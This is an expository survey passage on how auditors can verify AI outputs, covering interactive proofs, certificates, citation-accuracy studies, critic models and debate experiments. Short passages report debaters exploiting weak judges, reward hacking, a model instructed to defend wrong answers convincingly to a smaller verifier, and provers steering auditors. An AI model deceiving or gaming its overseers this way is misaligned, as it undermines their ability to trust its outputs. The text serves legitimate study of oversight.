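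Suppose h is wrong 20% of the time. The auditor can confirm that figure with a random sample. But the claim that no model in H is wrong less than 15% of the time is about every model in the class, just as the claim that no tour is shorter than 100 km is about every tour.

One of their protocols helps an auditor run a learning algorithm that needs the correct answers, or *labels*, for questions of its own choosing. The auditor has labels only for a random set of questions, so it asks the prover for the labels it needs and mixes in test questions whose labels it already knows. The prover can't tell which questions are tests. If 50 of the questions are tests and the prover lies about a tenth of all the questions, it escapes detection with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

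A prover can reduce the amount of data an auditor needs only up to a limit. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Mutreja and Shafer that expresses this limit in terms of a class's *VC dimension*, the size d of the largest set of questions on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Learning the best model in the class takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples, and the auditor in any PAC verification protocol still needs at least on the order of √d/ε². For d = 1,000,000, the auditor might need a thousand times less data than the learner, but no protocol can do much better.

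### Certificates that save data

PAC verification is interactive, so the developer would have to answer questions again for each new auditor. Ngo and Kim replace the interaction with a certificate that the developer publishes once. Anyone can then test it against data from the population they care about.

The method applies to algorithms that learn from *statistical queries*, which are requests for the share of a population that has some property. Such an algorithm works as long as every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true share. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

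Suppose an algorithm estimates the median income in a country by repeated halving. It first queries the share of people who earn less than 40,000 and gets 0.62. That is more than half, so it tries 20,000 and gets 0.31. It then tries 30,000, gets 0.49, and stops with 30,000 as its estimate. The certificate is the list of answers (0.62, 0.31, 0.49).

The auditor makes two checks. First, it runs the algorithm again, using the listed answers instead of data, and confirms that the result is 30,000. If the developer had listed an answer to a question about 50,000 after the first 0.62, the auditor would reject, because the algorithm would not have asked that question. Second, the auditor estimates all three shares from its own sample. It accepts if each estimate is within 2τ/3 of the listed answer, since the estimates may be off by up to τ/3.

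An auditor from a richer country might find that only 40% of people there earn less than 40,000, and would reject the same certificate. If the certificate passes, the result is valid for the auditor's own population, wherever the developer's data came from. Ngo and Kim call this property *universal soundness*.

The saving comes from knowing all the questions in advance. For a single fixed question and m random people, the share in the sample is off by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2mτ²). For k fixed questions, the probability that any of the shares is off by that much is at most

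2k · e^(−2mτ²).

To keep this small, m only has to grow as (log k)/τ². The developer can't use this argument, because each question depends on the previous answers and therefore on accidental features of the sample. After many rounds, the algorithm may be fitting those features instead of the population. Methods that guard against this need about √k/τ² samples, and nobody can do much better in general.

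Ignoring constants, for k = 1,000,000 questions and τ = 0.01, the developer needs 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million samples. The auditor needs about 13.8 × 10,000 = 138,000, roughly 70 times fewer. The certificate contains a million answers of about 7 bits each, less than a megabyte in total.

The developer must finalize the certificate before the auditor draws the sample. If the developer kept revising a rejected certificate and the auditor kept testing it on the same people, the questions would again depend on the data. Protecting the privacy of the people in the sample requires only a modestly larger sample, so a hospital could check a certificate without revealing much about any one patient.

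These certificates save data but no computation, because the auditor has to run the whole algorithm again. Ngo and Kim show that this is partly unavoidable when the auditor relies on statistical queries with tolerance τ close to ε and the prover may see those queries. An auditor that makes k such queries can answer them all with about (log k)/ε² samples, but Mutreja and Shafer proved that it needs at least about √d/ε² samples. The auditor must therefore make at least 2^(c√d) queries, for some constant c > 0. If c were 1, a class with d = 10,000 would require at least 2¹⁰⁰ queries, or about 10³⁰.

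Certifying the training of a large language model this way is impractical. Training might take 100,000 steps, each estimating a billion or more numbers. At 7 bits per number, the certificate would fill nearly 90 terabytes, and the auditor would have to repeat the training. Training also makes new random choices at every step. Ngo and Kim can certify algorithms that draw random numbers in a few stages, but their upper limit on the chance that cheating succeeds rises with each stage. If a cheater can try a million hashes, one stage multiplies the limit by about a million, and three stages by about 10¹⁷.

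### Two provers and two models

Labels can cost far more than computation. Checking one prediction about how two proteins interact may require making the proteins in a laboratory and photographing them with an electron microscope. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) ask how an auditor could choose the better of two models with as few such experiments as possible.

An auditor working alone needs about 1/η² labels to compare two error rates to within η. For η = 1%, that means 10,000 experiments, one per label. With a protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the auditor can get labels from one untrusted prover and test them by secretly running only about 1/η experiments, or 100.

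If at least one of two provers is honest, the auditor needs only one experiment. The auditor picks 10,000 random questions, and both provers report the correct answer and each model's answer to every question. If the reports agree, the auditor uses them. If they differ, the auditor picks one difference, finds the true value, and uses the report that had it right. This is refereed delegation applied to data, so it too fails if both provers make the same mistake.

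A random sample isn't enough to compare two models when both are very accurate. Suppose there are a million yes-or-no questions. Model A is wrong on 30 and model B on 50, including 20 that A also gets wrong. They give different answers to only 40 questions, and A is right on 30 of those. A random sample of 10,000 questions would contain none of the 40 about two times in three, but a few dozen questions drawn from the 40 would show that A is better.

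Canetti and colleagues designed a way for the two provers to help the auditor draw random questions from those on which the models differ, even if these are a tiny fraction of all questions. The auditor then needs about 1 + 1/ε² of these questions and still does at most one experiment. When all questions are equally likely and each answer is simply right or wrong, the chosen model's error is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. For other distributions and other measures of error, the factor is 3 + ε.

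The provers may have to do an enormous amount of work. If they know nothing about the models beforehand, they have to search all possible questions for differences between the models, and the number of questions doubles with every extra bit. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this, even if the provers can read the models' code, unless certain problems that researchers believe are exponentially hard turn out to be easier. The provers can do better when they already know something useful about how the models work.

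The auditor must also be able to choose which question to test. If it gets only random labelled examples, it needs at least about 1/η of them, even with two provers. The protocol only shows which model is better. If one model is wrong on 40% of proteins and the other on 45%, the auditor will correctly choose the first, although neither may be good enough to use.

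## What can an auditor do when no exact checker exists?

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a medical summary is accurate, a forecast is sound or a policy plan is wise. But these outputs usually contain smaller claims that a program can check, and an auditor can separate those from the rest. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a drug and gets this answer (the trial is fictional):

> In a year-long randomised trial, 30 of 200 patients on the drug had a stroke, compared with 50 of 200 on a placebo, so the drug cut the risk by 40%. According to the trial report, "no serious side effects were observed". The drug is therefore safe and effective, and it would prevent about 100 strokes among your clinic's 1,000 patients next year.

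| Part of the answer | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "30 of 200" and "50 of 200" | Compare both counts with the trial report | Whether the report is accurate |
| "cut the risk by 40%" | Recompute it: 15% is 40% less than 25% | Nothing, given the two counts |
| The quotation | Search the report for the exact words | Whether the words support the conclusion |
| "effective" | Calculate how easily chance could explain the difference | Whether the researchers ran the trial properly |
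| "safe" | Read the report and look for other evidence | Harms that nobody looked for |
| "about 100 strokes next year" | Recompute it: 10% of 1,000 is 100 | Whether the clinic's patients resemble those in the trial |

The checks get weaker further down the table. The arithmetic is certain, but the conclusion that the drug is "effective" rests on a statistical argument. If the drug did nothing, random assignment would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time, but that holds only if the assignment was random. Anyone can redo the multiplication in the prediction, but nobody can confirm its assumption about the clinic's patients from the text.

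A policy plan can be divided in much the same way. A program can confirm that the costs of a new bus network fit the budget and that every route has a driver. The effect on traffic is a prediction. Whether shorter journeys are worth higher fares depends on what people want, so someone has to decide that before there is anything to check.

Partial certificates are useful even when they leave the conclusion open. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, certificates settle 17 of them, and each of the other three has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Adding those three chances shows that the report has at most a 15% chance of containing any error, even if the errors tend to occur together. Without certificates, adding 5% for each of the 20 claims gives a useless upper limit of 100%.

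*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent submits each claim with a type of evidence and a pointer to the source. If the claim is that a user's savings goal for a house is $20,000, ordinary software fetches the stored value and compares it with the claim. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which sees only the claim and the cited content, to reduce bias from the agent's reasoning. The software comparison is exact, but the separate model call is a learned verifier, and an auditor has to measure how often it is wrong.

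Checking an answer claim by claim can't reveal what the answer leaves out. If the trial excluded everyone over 70 and most of the clinic's patients are older than that, the doctor needs to know about the exclusion, but omitting it doesn't make any sentence in the answer false.

### Why forecasts have no mathematical verifier

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, explain why some claims about the world can't have the kind of verifier that proofs have. A verifier can check a proof using mathematical definitions alone, but it can't confirm a model's forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow that way. Tomorrow's weather can't confirm the forecast either, because it might rain whether the true probability is 30%, 50% or 90%.

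An auditor can still test many forecasts together. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 unrelated days and those probabilities are correct, it should rain on about 70 of them, and 55 or fewer would be very unlikely. This test can reject a bad forecaster, but passing it proves little. In a place where it rains on 70% of days, a model that outputs 70% every day will pass, even though its forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

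Kim and Kang also propose a stricter definition of learning, under which a machine learns a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability and the machine can derive this convergence from axioms, definitions and recorded data. The derivation may not assume anything general about the data, such as that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption of most learning theory). They argue that a derivation from this assumption is circular, because to know that a set of cases shares one true probability, the machine would already have to know the probability it is trying to learn.

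The charge of circularity seems too strong. Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. Under the i.i.d. assumption, every toss has the same chance of heads, but whether that chance is nearer 30% or 70% has to be estimated from the data. By the bound used earlier for statistical queries, an estimate from 1,000 such tosses is within five percentage points of the true value at least 98% of the time. The assumption remains unproved, as Kim and Kang rightly say, so the certificate is conditional and only as strong as the auditor's reasons for thinking the tosses are alike.

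Their demand for certainty is also open to question. The machine must give its own convergence a probability of exactly 1, and they regard it as a lucky guesser if it gives anything less. But any finite record of coin tosses is compatible with any future, so nobody could learn a coin's bias in this sense without some assumption about the future. Their one worked example avoids the problem because it covers only the past. The machine has to find the probability of a given sentence in an "ideal corpus" of everything people have used up to some date, which it can do by counting. They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover sentences nobody has used yet, which language models deal with all the time. An auditor can accept the point about verifiers without accepting the definition of learning.

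### Citations

In the drug example, suppose the full sentence in the trial report is "In the first week, no serious side effects were observed." A search would find the quoted words, but the sentence doesn't support the claim that the drug is safe. Software can confirm that a source exists and contains certain words, but a reader usually has to judge whether those words support the claim. Even if they do, the source itself could be wrong.

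AI systems that search the web and write cited reports sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two earlier benchmarks of such systems. In the first, from 2025, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search). In the second, from 2026, which used 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

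*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions and scored each citation in three ways. For the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would therefore usually be reassured, even though the page often doesn't support the claim.

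Onweller and colleagues found that more searching made citations worse. When they raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when combining too many passages.

The absolute figures may be too low. The scoring was done by a language model, which marked claims as unsupported when it was uncertain. It was calibrated against a human review of 50 to 100 of its judgements. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so a model that cites once per paragraph could lose marks for its own linking sentences. The three benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so the lower figures from 2026 are not evidence that citations have got worse, and newer models may do better.

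An auditor can estimate the quality of a long report by checking a random sample of its claims. If 23 of its 100 cited claims are unsupported, an auditor who checks ten at random will find at least one of them more than 90% of the time. If only two are unsupported, the auditor will miss both about four times in five. So sampling can expose a careless report, but when a decision depends on one particular claim, somebody has to read the source for that claim.

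Often nobody checks the sources an AI answer cites. A 2026 experiment by Knor and colleagues on political search queries found that showing cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. If nobody follows a citation, it is a certificate that goes unverified, but it may still make the answer look more trustworthy.

### Critiques

An auditor can have another model criticise an answer to find out what it omits or distorts. The critic might point out that the quotation about side effects covers only the first week, and give the page number. That passage is a witness that the answer is misleading, and the doctor can check it in a moment, although finding it might have meant reading the whole report.

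If the critic finds no flaw, the doctor has no witness, because "this answer has no serious flaw" is a universal claim. As with the searches for exploits that Kang and Kim analyse, a better critic finds flaws sooner, but finding none is still not a certificate.

A critic's failure to find a flaw can still be evidence that an answer is sound if somebody has measured how often the critic misses flaws. Suppose 20% of answers are flawed and the critic never raises a false alarm. If it finds 90% of flaws, about 2% of the answers it passes are flawed, compared with about 15% if it finds only 30% of flaws. The usual way to measure the miss rate is to insert flaws on purpose and count how many the critic catches. However, natural flaws may be harder to spot, and a model trained to get past the critic will tend to produce the flaws it misses.

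In an early OpenAI study in 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, including flaws that others had planted to mislead them. When the researchers compared how well the models recognised bad answers with how well they explained what was wrong, the models seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't describe. This is another reason not to assume that an answer is sound because a critic reports no flaws.

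In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code, partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that people had rated flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model made this mistake less often than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs. An auditor therefore needs to check the model's critiques too, and a failing test is better evidence of a bug than a written description.

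Critics have since taken on harder material, with mixed results. OSVerify found real errors in eleven of OpenAI's mathematical preprints, but the models tested on REFUTE could rarely produce an input that made a subtly faulty program fail. Researchers have also begun to train models against their critics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of this kind. In one, training debaters with a weaker model as judge made answers to mathematical questions more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training by debate led to less *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

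### People and weaker models as judges

The debate theorems described earlier assume that the judge gets the last small question right, so experiments are needed to measure how well real judges do. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it.

Debate has worked best when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so judges had a partial certificate for each quotation and had to decide only what it proved. In work that Carro and colleagues review, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer alone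 when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, some mainstream and some sceptical. In 448 debate sessions, the judges assessed factual claims about the disease. They were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, and fewer of them abandoned a correct belief. Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

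Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects false beliefs on unfamiliar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Across five experiments, 507 people each chose a statement from a pair before and after reading one debate. The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the protocol had no effect.

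| Judge and protocol | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 51% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people, but 58% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The debate group started ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may be a return towards the average, and the two groups ended only about nine points apart. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value is 1.0, so the result doesn't support this claim.

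Debate raised accuracy for one of the two AI judges in the table and seems to have lowered it for the other, although that drop could be due to chance. In most other settings, the weaker models showed no improvement comparable to people's. Panels of AI judges didn't help significantly either, whatever their size. In panels of similar judges, minorities that were right switched to the wrong answer more often than minorities that were wrong switched to the right one. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed.

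*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tests a simpler arrangement, in which a weaker model questions a stronger one and accepts or rejects its answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers unchanged and only 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. In a stronger pair tested on the harder set, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73% of GPT-5.5's right answers but still accepted 37% of its wrong ones.

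The researchers also gave Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 6% of the time. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, the rate was 9%, a difference small enough to be chance. These results don't show how often a prover trained to deceive could succeed.

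Explanations can also mislead people. In a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers when the explanation was convincing. Dividing an argument among several people doesn't necessarily help. In a 2020 experiment where each judge saw only one step, the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied too much for the combined verdict to be reliable.

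### When the verifier is a person who makes mistakes

Interactive proofs usually assume that the verifier carries out each check correctly. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out what happens when the verifier is a person who sometimes slips. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes. The false claim then passes with probability at most

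cq + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − q).

In Freivalds' test of a matrix product, one check accepts a wrong product with probability at most q = 1/2. If a person makes a mistake in one check in ten, c is 0.9 and this limit rises to 0.55. Over twenty checks, the chance of accepting a wrong product is then at most 0.55²⁰, or about 6 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for someone who makes no mistakes.

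Checking mistakes do more harm when the answer is correct. If each check has a 10% chance of a mistake, the chance of completing all twenty without one is only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and any mistake may cause a correct product to be rejected. Adding checks therefore makes false claims less likely to pass but also increases the risk of rejecting true ones.

The rounds don't have to be independent for these limits to hold, but c and q must be valid after every possible course of the conversation, not just on average. Suppose nine reviewers in ten never make a mistake, while the tenth has misunderstood the test and passes everything. Together they perform 90% of checks correctly, as before. But a wrong product always passes when the tenth reviewer is on duty, so about 10% of wrong products get through however many checks there are. Fatigue can have a similar effect, and so can a prover that learns to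 present its evidence confusingly.

A prover can also steer the auditor's questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who asks a model for a schedule without conflicts. If the organiser asks only about entries that the model's answers bring to mind, the model can lead them away from a clash. Zhang and colleagues propose deciding in advance how often to check a random requirement from the complete list, and using the remaining questions freely.

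Random sampling can take more checks than going through the whole list. If a schedule has 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. To bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, an organiser who makes no mistakes needs 299 passed checks, and one who performs 90% of checks correctly needs 332. Going through the whole list once takes 100 checks and misses the conflict at most 10% of the time, so random sampling is the wrong method here. It is useful when a false claim must contain many errors, or when one random test covers the whole claim, as Freivalds' test does.

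Zhang and colleagues use assumed numbers to compare multiplying two matrices by hand with running five of Freivalds' tests for the same total effort. Direct multiplication, done correctly, would expose any error, but the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass up to 6.2% of the time. The five easier tests lower that limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product from 93.8% to 91.1%. Nobody has yet measured c for people questioning a language model, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

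### A rule against uncertified verdicts

An auditor who can't check an answer can at least demand that the system not present it as settled. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes this rule for AI systems that answer the public on high-stakes matters such as law and policy. The system may assert or deny a claim only if it can show a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must output "Undetermined" and give the reason.

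In Jülich's fictional example, a journalist reports that a cabinet secretary has leased public oil reserves on very favourable terms, and there are rumours that company executives gave him loans and gifts. A citizen asks the system whether he is corrupt. Under the declared standard, the secretary must have held office and awarded the leases, received a benefit worth at least $500,000, given the company favourable terms, and done so in exchange for the benefit. At first, records prove only the office and the leases, and the available documents put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000. That range includes the threshold, so the system outputs "Undetermined". Later, a congressional committee finds that he gave the terms in exchange for the payments, and new records put the benefit between $760,000 and $840,000. Every part of the standard now has support, so the system may assert that the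 secretary's conduct meets the standard for serious corruption.

The certificate shows that somebody chose the $500,000 threshold, and a citizen can still object to it. The certificate doesn't show that the committee was honest. Besides an authentic document, Jülich requires a structured finding or an accountable reviewer to confirm that the document supports the claim about the particular case, a step where many AI citations fail.

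A general allegation of corruption is harder to deny than to confirm, because one proven exchange confirms it, but denying it requires evidence that rules out every possible exchange. An innocent person could therefore remain "Undetermined" indefinitely, which may itself look suspicious. Jülich suggests that the system should also assess specific allegations, which name a particular payment and lease, because disproving any necessary part is enough to refute the allegation.

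A system that always returned a certified yes or no would be a decision procedure for the question. Where no such procedure exists, a system that never outputs "Undetermined" must sometimes give a verdict without a certificate, treat a missing proof as a disproof, or exclude hard cases. A low rate of "Undetermined" therefore does not by itself show quality, since an operator can achieve it by declaring difficult questions out of scope.

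The rule's main drawback is that the system withholds some true answers. Jülich doesn't measure how many, but two systems described earlier offer a rough indication. The best model trained to prove greatest common divisors left 26 correct answers in 1,000 unproven, and Koomullil's gate blocked 6.4% of sound answers.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about data only when Lean accepts a proof based on recorded tool results. For one question, the system lacked a rule for the required calculation, so it gave no answer and lost a point on the test. An ordinary system with the same tools ran the wrong calculation and happened to get the right number, but a user could not have told that lucky answer from a sound one.

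For the doctor's question about the drug, the rule would exclude more of the answer than it allowed. The system could state the two counts, the 40% reduction, the exact quotation with its context, and the fact that 10% of 1,000 is 100. It could not state that the drug is safe or that the clinic will see 100 fewer strokes, even if both turn out to be true.

An "Undetermined" result also leaves open what to do next. The doctor still has to treat the patient, and a benefits office may have to rule on a claim by a legal deadline. Jülich leaves institutions to decide in advance whether such cases go to a person, wait for more evidence or follow a default. He also wants them to track which groups get "Undetermined" most often, because people with poor records could face longer delays and closer scrutiny.
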